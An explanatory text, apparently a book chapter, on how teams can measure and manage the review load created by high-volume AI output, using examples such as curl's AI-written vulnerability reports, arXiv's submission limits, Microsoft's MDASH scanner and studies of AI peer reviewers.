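Taking logarithms of both sides gives t = ln 1.25 ÷ ln 1.03, which is about 7.5 months. More generally, with a starting load W₀, a growth rate g and a fixed capacity C, the time until the load overtakes capacity is

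t = ln(C ÷ W₀) ÷ ln(1 + g).

Capacity appears inside a logarithm, so each additional analyst adds less time than the previous one. Doubling the team to ten analysts would add about 23 months. Another five would add only about 14, because by then the load would be growing by many more hours each month.

Steady hiring doesn't solve the problem either. If the team adds hours gradually, at a rate equal to one new analyst every six months, its capacity grows by about four hours a month. The load grows by only three hours in the first month, so capacity grows faster at first. But because the load grows by 3% a month, each increase is larger than the last, and by the third year the load is rising by more than seven hours a month. It overtakes capacity after about 32 months, when the team is twice its original size. The team could keep up indefinitely only if its capacity also compounded, at 3% a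 month or more.

Faster checking has the same limitation if it is a one-off improvement. A tool that halves the time per finding postpones the problem by the same 23 months as doubling the staff. Naito calculates that a permanent 95% reduction in load would postpone the problem by only 11.4 years if the load grew by 30% a year and capacity stayed constant. A lower growth rate helps more, which is why Naito proposes a cap on submissions. If the supplier team's load grew by 1.5% a month, the team would have 15 months instead of 7.5 without hiring anyone.

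The algebra is simple, but the inputs are doubtful. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, meaning that nobody has yet estimated its values from real review work. Naito also has no direct evidence on how fast the time per item grows. The 3% in the example is invented too, and it is a strong assumption because it compounds to about 43% a year. A team that monitors a fixed list of suppliers may see the number of findings level off.

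Naito also had in mind patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where outsiders decide how much to submit. An analytic team usually controls its own model, so it can ask for less output. The formula is most useful to such a team as advance warning of how soon it will have to reduce its requests.

### The team at 2,000 findings a week

At 3% growth a month, the supplier team would take about four and a half years to go from 400 findings a week to 2,000. The same increase could happen in an afternoon if somebody connected the model to a second news archive or removed a limit on the length of its list.

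| Findings a week | Review load | Coverage ratio | Time available per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 hours | 1.25 | 18.75 minutes |
| 500 | 125 hours | 1.00 | 15 minutes |
| 1,000 | 250 hours | 0.50 | 7.5 minutes |
| 2,000 | 500 hours | 0.25 | 3.75 minutes |

With 2,000 findings, the team would need 20 analysts to check everything properly. Its five analysts could spend 3.75 minutes on each finding. If classifying a finding takes two minutes, less than two minutes remain for a judgement that needs twelve.

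Alternatively, they could check 500 findings properly and leave 1,500 unread. If they picked the 500 at random, they would expect to find 10 of the 40 that matter and miss the other 30, but they would know which findings they had checked and could say so in the briefing. If they spent 3.75 minutes on each finding instead, all 2,000 would be marked as checked, but nobody would know how reliable the checks were.

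### How to measure the load

A manager needs three numbers. The number of findings is the easiest to get, because the software can count them. Capacity takes more care to work out, because it is only the time that qualified people have for the work, excluding meetings, holidays and the hours of colleagues without the necessary expertise. If reviewers are tired, their effective capacity may be lower than their timesheets show.

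The time per finding is the easiest figure to get wrong. Suppose the manager of the supplier team looks at last month's records and finds that analysts spent an average of 3.75 minutes on each of 2,000 findings. That comes to 125 hours, exactly the team's capacity, so the coverage ratio appears to be 1. But the analysts spent 3.75 minutes on each finding only because they had no more time, so the calculation is circular. To avoid this, the manager should ask a few analysts to check a random sample of findings to the required depth without a deadline, and time them.

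An average can also hide problems that are concentrated in a few places, as with the busiest analysts in the FactSet study. A team may have a comfortable ratio over the month but a very poor one on the two days before a board meeting, or enough hours overall but only one person who reads Polish, so it is worth calculating the ratio separately for each person and for the busiest days.

### Signs that a team is overloaded

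The most visible sign of overload is a growing backlog. If 600 findings arrive each week and the team can check 500, 1,000 are waiting after ten weeks. By Little's law, a standard result about queues, the average wait is the backlog divided by the number of items completed per week, so a new finding waits about two weeks. A report of a factory fire may be useless by then. But a team that has to clear its list by Friday may be overloaded and have no backlog, because its analysts check each finding faster.

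The manager should therefore also watch how long analysts spend on each finding and what share they accept. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who have fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are on average less likely to be valid. If analysts spend less time on each finding and accept more of them, they may be letting weak ones through. The model may instead have improved, so a colleague should thoroughly recheck a few accepted findings to find out.

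The number of errors that reviewers catch can be misleading, because it can rise even when they miss far more. Suppose 10% of findings are wrong. With 400 findings and enough time, analysts might catch 36 of the 40 errors. With 2,000 findings and little time, they might catch only 40 of 200. The manager would see slightly more errors caught than before, but the number missed would have risen from 4 to 160. These detection rates are invented, but the same thing can happen whenever volume rises and reviewers pay less attention. Corrected briefings, supplier complaints and other signs of missed errors are more informative, but they arrive late.

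Other signs appear in the briefings and in how people use them. One week's briefing may cite more sources than the last but leave contradictions between them unresolved, like the conflicting signals in the FactSet reports. Analysts may start to accept findings because they come from a well-known newspaper, without looking at the content. Recipients may also stop acting on the briefings. Investors traded less around the FactSet reports after Mercury's launch, and the drop equaled 21% of the average for all reports, though readers can lose interest for many other reasons.

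No single sign proves that a team is overloaded. Naito recommends comparing daily workload with later error rates for each type of task, finding the point where errors begin to rise, and setting the limit somewhat below it. In the supplier team, errors may well begin to rise before each analyst reaches 20 findings a day, the number that 15 minutes per finding would allow over a five-day week.

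## Limiting the volume and the form of what arrives

Once a team knows how many findings it can check, it can reduce its load before anyone starts reading. The simplest way is to ask the model for less, by narrowing the question, the sources or the period. A program can also merge findings about the same event. If other people send the findings, the team can cap how many each person sends, charge for them or make senders wait. It can also require a form that is quick to check, such as one claim per finding, with a short summary and a link to the source.

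Asking for less is easy, but people have little reason to do it when generating more is so cheap. In an example from the security software company Contrast Security, quoted in Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, sorting them would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the arithmetic is simple. If the person ordering the scan also had to pay for the sorting, they would probably scan less or ask only for the most serious flaws.

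The other measures are harder to judge without an example. The small software project curl tried several of them in 2026, and its lead developer wrote about the results as they came in.

### False reports and the end of curl's bug bounty

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and games consoles, in perhaps thirty billion installations. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and maintains it with a small team. Outsiders who think they have found a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, send the team a report. From April 2019 curl ran a bug bounty, which paid for confirmed vulnerabilities, through the reporting platform HackerOne. By its end, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), the bounty had paid out over $100,000 for 87 of them.

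In 2025 the curl team received a growing number of reports written with AI about problems that did not exist. One cited a function that does not exist in curl, along with an invented debugging session and a crash that never happened. It was polite, confident and well formatted. The maintainers had to investigate such reports because any of them might be genuine.

They tried milder measures first. According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. That worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026.

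### Better reports and more work

At the same time, curl moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The number of reports fell sharply. But GitHub lacked features the team wanted, such as private comments for maintainers and labels for AI-written reports, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports.

Later reports were different. In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) said they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double the rate in earlier years. The team was confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, slightly more than in 2024, and invented reports had almost disappeared. In one fairly typical week, seven reports arrived and the team confirmed one (Stenberg's weekly email, 11 April 2026). By late May, the team was receiving more than one report a day.

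Better reports did not reduce the maintainers' workload. An invented report takes time to dismiss, but a real vulnerability also requires them to judge its severity, write a fix, find out when the flaw entered the code, publish an advisory and discuss all of this with the reporter. Stenberg writes in his slides that assessing and understanding each issue takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer.

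Accurate reports of ordinary bugs made up about 43% of the year's reports before November. Including vulnerabilities, nearly 60% of reports gave the team something to fix. Suppose, for illustration, that dismissing a false report takes one hour and dealing with a real problem takes eight. A hundred reports with 20 real problems would then take 240 hours, and 200 reports with 120 real problems would take 1,040. The work can therefore more than quadruple when the number of reports doubles.

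The form of the reports made things worse. Stenberg complains in *ignore the slop* that every report now runs to hundreds of lines and often repeats its explanation several times. Duplicates are common because different people run similar tools on the same code. Each duplicate can be long, detailed and differently worded, so a maintainer has to read some way into it before recognising that the flaw has already been reported.

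Stenberg, who usually worked about 50 hours a week, was spending nearly all his days on reports, and his other work suffered. His wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time. In his weekly email of 5 June 2026, he apologised to contributors for not getting through more of their proposed changes. This is one maintainer's account of his own workload, but the rising number of published vulnerabilities supports it.

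### Did ending the payments help?

The false reports stopped soon after the payments ended. Ending the payments may have helped, since a bounty rewards people for sending in guesses. But curl also changed platforms on the same day, and Stenberg's *curl security moves again* (2026) suggests that the move may partly explain the drop in February. Some reporters may not have found the new address yet.

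AI models were also improving. When Stenberg asked informally on social media, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same trend. The end of curl's bounty can't explain the change in their reports. Better models seem a more likely cause of most of the improvement, though it is impossible to say how much. A fair test would compare projects that kept their bounties with similar projects that ended them, on the same platform over the same months. The curl case does show that removing the reward was not enough to keep the volume down.

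### A month without reports

In July the project accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with a paid support contract. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Stenberg ignored the one report that reached his private email address. There were no emergencies, and the maintainers rested and returned to features and documentation they had neglected.

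A pause only postpones the work, however, and Stenberg expected a queue of saved-up reports, with more duplicates than usual. Reports kept coming, and the October release fixed the 22 vulnerabilities announced in Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). The team rated one of them "high", a grade it had given only twice since 2021. The report of that flaw arrived on 15 September, and the team confirmed it within hours and brought the release forward by two weeks. The pause was uneventful partly by luck, because the same report might have waited a month if it had arrived in early July.

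On 26 October the project began sharing the work instead, by asking people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* explains how outsiders can follow each case and object to a rating. He expects more people to share the work on each report, but doesn't expect the total to fall. The drawback is that attackers can read about a flaw before users have the fix, so serious flaws stay private.

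The maintainers have become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, and they increasingly refuse cases that depend on a combination of settings nobody is likely to use. They had considered dismissing low-severity reports altogether, but a reporter can appeal to the organisation that runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and if the flaw is real, someone else will enter it in the catalogue.

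### Rules on the form of a report

Stenberg has also written a guide for people who report flaws. A report should begin with a few sentences, written by a person, that explain the problem and its consequences. He calls this a reality check, since a reporter who can't write them probably doesn't understand the flaw. The report should also include the software version, a proposed fix, even an imperfect one, and a reproducer, which is a small program or script that makes the flaw appear. Someone with several findings should ask how the team would like to receive them.

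These rules move work from the reader to the sender, who often has more time for it. If a report lacks a reproducer, the maintainers must build one themselves to understand the flaw and test the fix. Writing a reproducer used to take a lot of effort, but AI models can now do it after "a prompt or two", so the requirement is easier to meet and a reproducer is weaker evidence of the sender's effort.

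A scan in November gave a rough idea of how much such rules can achieve. The curl team had enrolled in OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches important free software for vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the first message listed 45 suspected vulnerabilities, each with a report and reproducer and many with a proposed fix. The team judged 41 to be real problems, of which five were vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three of the other four were not bugs, and the proposed fix for the last would have created the flaw described in the report.

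The reproducers could show that curl behaved in a certain way, but not that the behavior would ever matter to a user. Similarly, a link to a source can confirm an analyst's finding without making it important. The team's stricter standard for vulnerabilities also lowered the count, so the figure of five in 45 reflects that standard as well as the scanner.

Stenberg thought the November reports were still too long. He filed them one by one over several days so that his colleagues wouldn't receive them all at once. Any recipient of a large delivery can limit the rate in this way.

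### Do outside reports deserve an answer?

People opposed to AI have told Stenberg to ignore AI-written reports. He replies that many of the reports describe real flaws, and that a flaw found by AI is just as dangerous to users as any other. curl's maintainers have a reputation to protect and customers who pay for secure releases. He thinks ignoring the reports would come close to betraying curl's users.

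Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, takes a different view in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026). Maintainers of free software may ignore ordinary suggestions, but they have long treated vulnerability reports as an exception. The reporter offered a rare insight and kept it confidential until a fix was ready, and in return the maintainers owed a prompt response and public credit. Valsorda argues that neither the insight nor the confidentiality is worth much now, because maintainers can run the same models as outside researchers, and so can attackers, who therefore don't need to wait for a published report. The scarce resource is the ability to tell which potential flaws are real, and an unknown outsider can't help much with that.

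A few days before writing the essay, Valsorda had argued that curl's pause went too far. When the essay appeared, Valsorda was still uneasy about dropping a report, but could no longer find an argument that answering reports was the best way to protect users.

Both want real flaws fixed, but they disagree about whether a maintainer's own scan would find what outsiders find. The many duplicates suggest that it often would, and Stenberg himself says that if curl hadn't asked for the November scan, someone else would probably have reported the same flaws. But the project had already used several AI scanners, which led to between two and three hundred fixes, and outsiders still found more vulnerabilities. They may try different prompts, use newer models or spend more time. Ignoring all outside reports would therefore miss some real flaws, at least for now.

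Valsorda's argument is stronger as advice on where to spend time. A team that runs its own model can choose when to run it, what to ask and what form the answer takes, but it has none of these choices when others send it more than it can handle. An analytic team that receives unrequested AI reports from consultants or vendors could apply the same test by asking whether the sender knows anything the team's own model could not have found.

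### Limits in research publishing

Researchers face a similar excess of papers. arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before or without peer review, relies on volunteer moderators. In October 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. According to The Decoder, arXiv complained that many of the review articles were little more than annotated bibliographies, which AI makes easy to produce in bulk.

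Two more restrictions followed in 2026. Since 21 January, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field, as the journalist Nicola Jones (2026) reported. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told her that the rule was mainly meant to discourage very junior, unskilled people from "sending some rubbish to arXiv". Under limits arXiv announced in October, an author may now submit at most two new papers per calendar month and have at most three active submissions at a time.

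Requiring proof of acceptance leaves the checking to journals, which are also overloaded. Requiring an endorsement shifts some of it to a colleague, and endorsements are harder to get for a capable newcomer who knows nobody in the field. The monthly limit requires no judgement about quality, but it restricts a careful researcher with three good papers as much as someone with three bad ones. Still, the moderators needed relief. In July, CERN Courier reported that arXiv's rejection rate had risen and that the number of papers held for closer examination had risen even faster.

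A per-person limit affects only people who would otherwise exceed it. If a thousand authors each post two papers, they stay within arXiv's rule and still add 2,000 papers a month. If AI mostly enables more people to submit one or two papers, the limit will do little to reduce the total.

### Capping the load without judging content

A limit on the number of items also gives people a reason to put more into each one. Naito's proposal, Flow-by-Flow, is meant to deal with this in places such as patent offices and journals. It aims to control how much work reaches reviewers without judging whether any submission is good. If AI made that judgement, what gets in would depend on its errors, and if people made it, they would use up the time the limit is supposed to protect.

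The design therefore scores each submission on things a program can count. For a research paper, these might be words, references and figures. The program divides each count by the median for a fixed set of earlier papers, giving x₁, x₂ and so on. It treats any result below 1 as 1 and multiplies the results together, with weights w that each institution would estimate from its own records of review time:

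S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

Suppose all the weights are 1. A paper with the median number of words, references and figures scores 1, and a paper with twice the median of each scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A paper with ten times the median number of words, but only a fifth of the median references and figures, scores 10 × 1 × 1 = 10, because ratios below 1 count as 1. Without that rule it would score 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and an author could lower the score of a very long paper by keeping its reference list short.

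Authors with a verified identity, a low score and few recent submissions join the queue directly. The institution caps total review time, for instance at 100 hours a week, and carries unfinished work over to the next week. The cap protects reviewers even if the score is inaccurate, but it doesn't keep the queue short. If submissions keep growing, the institution must either admit a shrinking share of them or let the wait grow indefinitely.

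Anyone who exceeds the limits can still submit, but Naito argues that each extra submission should require a verified person to spend some of their own time, because a fee high enough to deter a rich company would exclude many other people. For example, the submitter could wait in an office that checks their identity at the start and end. With a base time of two hours, a submission that scored eight times the threshold would require 16 hours. Someone can easily generate 100,000 drafts, but would then have to arrange 100,000 periods of waiting to submit them. Naito doesn't recommend this system as it stands, and presents it only to show that such a system is possible.

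Patent offices already charge for countable features, such as the number of claims, and applicants adjust to the fees. After the European Patent Office raised its fees for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. A score that combines several features is harder to evade, but language models can help applicants do it because they are good at tasks such as shortening a text to fifteen pages without losing its scope.

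Naito ran a simulation with 100,000 random combinations of assumed growth rates and other values. With more hiring and training alone, the load exceeded the reviewers' capacity after a median of five years. With the score and a limit on submissions, it took eight, and the median gain was three years. The gain depends heavily on how long the score keeps working. If authors learn to evade it completely within about six years, the design does better than hiring and training alone in fewer than half of the combinations. Naito thinks authors might learn to do so in only one or two years. Nobody has tried the design, so the results follow only from the simulation's assumptions and don't establish what would happen in a real patent office.

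The limit on submissions per verified person is the more reliable part. In the simulation, it never did worse than hiring and training alone, as long as running it took no resources from them. If the work per item doesn't grow, the limit may be all an institution needs.

These measures raise considerable problems of fairness. Waiting is hardest for disabled people, those who live far from an office and those who can't spare the time, while a wealthy company can pay others to wait. Naito suggests a maximum wait, exemptions for hardship and a legal filing date that does not depend on the queue. Limits per person would be especially hard to justify for courts, because access to them is a right. Naito replies that an overloaded institution rations its attention anyway, through delays and hasty reviews, or by favouring applicants with a good reputation. That is true, but it doesn't show that three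 uncertain years are worth the burden, and Naito accepts that nobody has estimated either the benefit or the burden. The proposal is that journals and private platforms start with the limit, the score and the cap on reviewers' hours, and leave out the waiting.

### Limits for a team with its own model

The five analysts who monitor a manufacturer's suppliers have an easier problem. Their 2,000 findings a week come from their own model, so they don't need identity checks or waiting rooms. They could ask the model only about suppliers of parts that the factory can't easily replace, or tell it to leave out changes of address. Asking for "the 100 most important findings" would be riskier, because the model would decide what is important and the analysts wouldn't see what it left out.

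They should also be careful with limits on countable features such as length, which say nothing about importance.

Merging duplicates is safer if the original items stay attached, because an analyst can then notice and separate items that don't belong together. For example, a program that combines all items about one supplier from the same week might put a port strike and a factory fire into a single finding.

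Suppose merging reduces the 2,000 findings to 1,500. The team also requires each finding to make one claim, state whether it is a reported fact or an inference, and quote the passage it is based on. If this cuts the average time per finding from 15 minutes to ten, the weekly review load falls from 500 hours to 250. Both reductions are hypothetical and fairly optimistic. The team still has only 125 hours, so it can check half of the remaining findings and needs a way to choose which half.

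## Filtering with rules and with a second model

Teams usually build a filter from several steps, with the cheapest first so that the expensive ones have less to process.

### Rules and near-duplicates

The simplest filter is a fixed rule, such as dropping every finding about a company that isn't on the supplier list. A rule gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing to run, and anyone on the team can read it. But it covers only the cases its author thought of.

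Models can help people write better rules. GitHub uses them this way to find software flaws. Its slides describe models' findings as "sometimes brilliant, sometimes hallucinated", so its engineers turn the best patterns a model finds into fixed queries and run those across thousands of projects. Similarly, an analyst who notices that the model keeps reporting changes of address can write a rule that removes those reports, and a colleague can inspect the rule.

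Another step removes near-duplicates. A program converts each finding into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and |a| is the length of a when a is treated as an arrow. A result of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a result near 0 means the texts have little in common. The program merges any pair whose result is above a chosen cut-off.

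The cut-off is hard to choose. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, used this measure on reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The average similarity was 0.470 between human reviews of different papers and 0.811 between human reviews of the same paper. Reviewers of one paper often notice different problems, so a cut-off of 0.8 would merge many reviews that an author needs to read separately. The scores also depend on the program that makes the embeddings, so a team has to read some pairs on either side of its cut-off. Opposite statements, such as "The port will reopen on Monday" and "The port will not reopen on Monday", may well score as near-duplicates.

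### A model judge with a rubric

Rules and similarity scores can't show whether a finding matters. To assess that, many teams use a model judge, a language model that scores or sorts output, often from another model. The judge works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. The supplier team's rubric might include questions about whether the event affects a part that the factory can't replace within a month, whether the quoted passage supports the claim, and whether last week's briefing already covered the event. Narrow questions like these are better than "Is this important?" because an analyst can check whether each answer is right.

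Settling the criteria in advance also helps. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) had a model compare pairs of reviews of the same paper. They first had the model decide, from the paper alone, which topics were relevant, and they fixed that list before the comparison began. Otherwise the model might have favored a review by counting a topic as relevant just because that review covered it well.

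Model judges can be very lenient. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* reports a similar result for 300 manuscripts sent to eye-medicine journals. Human reviewers initially rejected 73% of them, while ChatGPT and Gemini each rejected 2%. These are older models, but a team that filtered its output using such verdicts would have almost as much to read as before.

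If a model reviewer is merely too lenient, a team can easily correct for that by ignoring its verdicts and keeping only the highest-scoring tenth. This works as long as good items score higher than bad ones. Baumann and colleagues tested that on 8,015 ICLR papers with at least one human-written and one AI-written review. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. It was 82% for human scores and 71% for AI scores, compared with 50% for random scores, so the AI scores carried some information, but less than the human scores. The people who made the final decisions had seen the reviews, so the figures partly reflect the reviews' influence on those decisions.

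### Sending uncertain cases to people

A cascade orders these steps from cheapest to most expensive. Rules and duplicate removal come first, then a cheap model scores the remaining findings. A stronger model examines those with middling scores, and people decide the cases that are still uncertain. An analyst can often decide a case in two minutes, because they only need to judge whether the finding deserves a full check.

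Each step can also lose important findings, and the losses add up. If three steps each keep 96.5% of them and their mistakes are unrelated, the cascade keeps 0.965 × 0.965 × 0.965, or about 90%. A team that tests each step separately may find all three acceptable and not notice that together they lose about one important finding in ten.

### What the filter does to the team's week

Suppose the supplier team builds a filter with 90% recall and applies it to all 2,000 weekly findings, each of which still takes 15 minutes to check. The filter also has a false positive rate of 10%, meaning it keeps one in ten of the findings that don't matter. It therefore keeps 36 of the 40 findings that matter and 196 of the other 1,960. The team needs 58 hours to check these 232 findings, well within the 125 hours it has.

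The precision is 36 ÷ 232, or about 16%. Because the base rate is so low, a false positive rate of only 10% makes about five out of six findings on the list useless. The filter still helps a great deal, because analysts now spend about 1.6 hours for each finding that matters, compared with 12.5 hours when they read at random.

The filter also drops four findings that matter, and because nobody sees them, nobody can complain about them. Analysts will notice the 196 useless findings and may well complain, so a manager who responds only to complaints will keep making the filter stricter.

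### Choosing a threshold

A model judge usually scores each finding, and the team sets the minimum score for staying on the list. This threshold trades precision against recall. The table shows the filter at its present setting and at two invented alternatives.

| Threshold | Findings that matter, kept | Others kept | Precision | Review time | Findings that matter, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
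| High | 28 | 59 | 32% | 22 hours | 12 |
| Middle | 36 | 196 | 16% | 58 hours | 4 |
| Low | 39 | 451 | 8% | 122.5 hours | 1 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds about 36 hours and gains eight findings that matter, or 4.5 hours each. Lowering it from middle to low adds another 64.5 hours and gains only three, or 21.5 hours each. The low threshold has the worst precision, but it may still be the best choice if missing a finding has serious consequences.

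The cost of a miss can be put into a simple rule. If p is the probability that a finding matters, c the cost of checking it and M the cost of missing it when it does matter, a check is worthwhile when

p × M > c, or p > c ÷ M.

Suppose an hour of an analyst's time costs €80, so a check costs €20, and a miss costs the company €2,000 on average. Any finding with more than a 1% chance of mattering is then worth checking. Of the 258 extra findings under the low threshold, 3 matter, or 1.2%, so checking them is just worth the cost. If a miss could stop the factory and cost €200,000, the cut-off falls to 0.01%. Even the findings that the low threshold discards would then be worth checking, since about one in 1,500 of them matters. In that case the team has a good argument for hiring more analysts rather than tightening its filter.

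The rule also suggests different thresholds for different findings, since a missed warning does far more harm when it concerns the only maker of a vital part than when it concerns a supplier of office paper. A judge's score is not a probability, so the team has to use findings it has already checked to see how many with a given score turned out to matter. Those findings must include some that the filter discarded, or the team will learn nothing about what the filter misses.

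Published tools show a similar trade-off. On a benchmark of 78 papers, Carnegie Mellon University reports that its AI reviewer made 4.7 points per paper with a precision of 95.5%, while a rival made 18.6 points with a precision of 57.6%. The first therefore made roughly four or five good points per paper and hardly any bad ones, while the second made about eleven good and eight bad. An author with time to check every point might reasonably prefer the longer list. Because the systems are different, the gap may be due to better technology as well as a different threshold.

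### How MDASH filters its own findings

Software security has some of the most elaborate filters, because a false report can waste days of an engineer's time. In May 2026 Microsoft announced MDASH (multi-model agentic scanning harness), which looks for vulnerabilities in code using more than 100 AI agents, each a model with instructions and tools for one task.

According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed*, MDASH first indexes the code and works out where an attacker could get in. Scanning agents then examine the code and produce candidate findings, each with a hypothesis and evidence. Other agents argue for and against each candidate. The system then merges findings that describe the same flaw, such as those that a single patch would fix. Finally, where the type of flaw allows it, MDASH builds and runs an input that triggers the flaw.

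Taesoo Kim, who leads the work, explains the debate in Microsoft's *From research to reality*. When his team reported bugs, developers often first replied that the behaviour was intended and documented. The team therefore had one agent act as a defensive developer and another as someone who writes attacks. If the agents can't agree, they vote, and MDASH marks the finding as less certain and spends more effort on it in later stages. As in the cascade, disagreement among models determines where the system looks harder.

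Many scanners also report dangerous-looking code without establishing that an attacker could reach it. MDASH's final stage addresses this weakness. For a program that displays PDF files, it would try to create a PDF that crashes the program. A developer can then open the file and see the crash without having to trust the model's reasoning.

Kim also says that a general model without a specialised role finds more than half of the bugs, though these are relatively shallow. The specialised agents look for narrow types of flaw that the general model would miss. This may matter to teams outside security too, since a single broad prompt may find the obvious items and reveal little about the rest.

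### MDASH's test results

Microsoft tested MDASH on a small driver, a program that controls a device, in which engineers had planted 21 vulnerabilities. MDASH found all 21 and reported no false positives. The driver had never been public, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The researchers also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components to see whether it would find flaws that Microsoft had confirmed over the previous five years. It found 96% of 28 flaws in one and all seven in the other.

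MDASH reproduced 88.45% of the 1,507 real vulnerabilities in CyberGym, a public benchmark, which was the highest score at the time. The benchmark supplies a general description of each flaw, so this was easier than searching without one. In most cases where MDASH looked in the wrong part of the code, the description was vague.

Microsoft warns that the tests on old flaws don't predict how many future ones MDASH will find. The samples are also small enough that a scanner with a true recall of 85% would find at least 27 of 28 flaws about one time in sixteen, and all seven of seven about one time in three. The 96% recall depended partly on an add-on that Microsoft wrote for that component to build the special log files needed to trigger its flaws.

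The tests provide much less evidence about precision. It is encouraging that the scanner reported no false positives on a small driver full of planted flaws, but flaws are far rarer in ordinary code, so it would have many more chances to be wrong for each flaw it found. MDASH also helped find 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows, four of them critical. However, iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* notes that Microsoft published neither its false positive rates nor the number of candidates that yielded those 16. A customer would need at least one of these figures to estimate how much work the tool creates.

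### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

A later pilot gives a rough idea of how much output has to be filtered out. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026), Wolf and Cochran describe how GitHub and Microsoft used MDASH on six open-source projects and turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked, private reports. "Thousands" means at least 2,000, so fewer than 5% of the raw findings became reports. Many of the rest may have been duplicates or too minor to report, rather than false.

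The Taiwanese news report *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026) describes a trial in which Microsoft and GitHub suggested fixes for vulnerabilities in open-source projects. A Microsoft security model did the first scan, and GitHub's security staff removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out a fix, which took an average of about two days per project. By 15 November the projects had fixed 55 of the reported vulnerabilities and released 14 of the fixes.

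One maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program in the pilot, said reading and understanding a security report usually took between 30 minutes and an hour. At that rate, 2,000 raw findings would take at least 1,000 hours, while 99 reports would take about 50 to 100. This saves the maintainers a lot of time, but part of the saving came from seven specialists whom Microsoft paid and most organisations don't have. A maintainer of Netty, another project in the pilot, said the bottleneck was now fixing flaws rather than finding them.

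Microsoft's work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, also depended on maintainers' decisions. Its 59 bug reports led to 33 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and 38 accepted fixes (Zhang, 2026, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*). These are good results for a scanner, but again they describe reports that had already passed the filter.

### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl

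The maintainers of curl, a file-transfer project, were already struggling with incoming reports when they received another in May 2026. Someone had scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code with Mythos, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

Stenberg and his colleagues spent several hours on the five and agreed with one, which they rated as low severity. Three were false positives about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug.

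According to the scan's description of its method, the model went back to the source code to verify every candidate before recording it. "Confirmed" therefore meant that the model had looked again and reached the same conclusion. The three false positives are the kind of mistake that MDASH's defensive developer is meant to catch, but nobody has tested whether it would have caught them.

Five findings are too few to estimate precision, and curl is unusually well tested. The same report described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives. The model was good at recognising defects but worse at deciding which were vulnerabilities. Stenberg has noticed the same weakness in other AI reports and in human ones. An analyst's filter will often have the same problem with findings that are true but unimportant.

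### AI reviewers and human reviewers

Peer review offers a much larger test of models as judges, since researchers can compare AI and human reviews of the same papers. King and Worthington made a particularly demanding comparison using 124 paper drafts that academics had submitted to a Harvard service, which pays carefully chosen experts to write detailed, constructive reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

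Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft twice, once with the human experts' guidelines and no tools, and once with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, from a different company, judged the reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample of them. Both GPT-5.5 and the editors preferred the AI reviews to the human ones by wide margins on every criterion. The AI reviews contained no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews.

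Because models may prefer text written by other models, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and tested again. They also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. But the Harvard service tells reviewers to help authors revise rather than focus on whether a paper meets a journal's standard, and a filter mostly has to decide whether items meet a standard. The study is therefore strong evidence that models can find and explain problems, but weaker evidence that they can choose which of 2,000 items to keep.

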